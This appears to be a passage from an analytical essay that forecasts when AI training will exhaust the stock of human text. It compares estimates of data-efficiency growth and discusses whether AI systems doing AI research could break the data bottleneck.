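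The table converts compute gains into values of h by taking square roots, as for the figure of 0.4, except in the first row, which uses the data rate that Ho and colleagues fitted. All the dates are calculated with full credit for improvement and 2.4-fold growth in demand.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in compute efficiency | h | Exhaustion date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, fitted data rate | 2.6 | 2.5 | No date |
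| Ho and colleagues, gain shared equally between data and parameters | 3 | 1.7 | 2034 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, compared with an LSTM | 2.1 | 1.4 | 2031 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, compared with a dense transformer | 1 | 1 | 2028 |
| Patel and Han, text and recipe | 1.57 | 1.25 | 2029 |
| Patel and Han, recipe only | 1.24 | 1.1 | 2028 |

(The 3 is the yearly rate that Epoch AI's review lists for the study, with an interval from 1.5 to 64.)

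The later studies point to much slower growth than the fitted 2.5-fold a year. An annual factor of 1.1 to 1.2 seems reasonable for improvements in training methods, with 1.5 as a high case. Experiments on single methods imply a similar rate. The central usable multiplier for ensembling and regularization was 1.5, so if developers took four years to adopt those methods, efficiency would grow about 1.1-fold a year. The one-time multiplier and the growth rate describe the same progress, so a forecaster should use only one of them for it.

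Estimates of overall software progress have meanwhile risen. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho's best guess is that compute efficiency grows 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. It would be a mistake to convert this into a yearly gain in data efficiency by taking its square root, 3.2, which would remove the exhaustion date from the forecast. The estimate includes *post-training*, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, and Ho thinks that better data accounts for much of the progress. Some of that data comes from larger models, and the estimate leaves out the text and compute used to train them.

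Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that what forecasters call algorithmic progress is mainly better data. The person who shared the essay on a forum inferred that, if Millidge is right, progress should slow once developers run out of data, which the poster expected between 2028 and 2031. Efficiency growth would then slow just when the forecast depends on it.

### AI systems as researchers

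All these rates describe research by people. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that the trend could break once AI systems can do AI research as well as people. They could improve the software behind their successors, which would then do better research. This loop could produce a learning algorithm that needs no more data than a person does.

According to Forethought, a shortage of data wouldn't stop this loop. Software progress means getting the same abilities from less compute and less data, and researchers can use the same data in every experiment. Humans show that far more efficient learning is possible. Researchers could look for it in several ways, including better training algorithms, in-context learning, synthetic data and entirely new designs. An algorithm developed on digital tasks should carry over to other tasks, as the transformer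 did from text to images and sound, even though a trained network often generalizes badly.

The argument concedes several obstacles:

- AI systems know today's methods from millions of human-written explanations and programs. A new method would have no such literature, so a system that learns slowly from few examples might fall below human level as soon as it changed the field.
- Much recent progress has come from extracting high-quality material from human experts and their work. Beyond the level of the best humans, AI systems would have to create better data themselves.
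- If improvements work only in larger training runs, progress would slow when compute does. Forethought thinks this could very plausibly block the loop, but classes it as a shortage of compute.

Forethought expects the first two to slow the process without stopping it, and would be surprised if the limits on data more than doubled the time it takes.

The weakest part of the argument is its starting point, past growth in sample efficiency. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years and thinks developers have mainly widened and improved the data. Forethought agrees that the record is unclear, and is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match human efficiency. Much of past software progress may have come from something else, so extrapolating it doesn't establish that the loop would raise h. The experiments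 by Patel and Han strengthen this objection, at least for small models. Patel and Han also report a reply from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could test new datasets by trial and error, so progress on data might speed up too. Faster progress on data would help AI development generally, but better curation wouldn't add to the stock of human text.

The argument also gives no date, which matters most for an exhaustion forecast. Suppose efficiency grows 1.2-fold a year until AI-run research raises the rate to 5-fold, a number chosen only for illustration. If that happens at the start of 2028, the effective stock grows faster than demand, and demand never catches up. If it happens at the start of 2030, developers will have reached the limit about a year earlier, and demand on the old trend will be about twice the effective stock. At 5-fold growth, they would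 close that gap in another year. A forecaster who takes this possibility seriously should give it a separate probability and starting year, since an average h would combine two very different futures.
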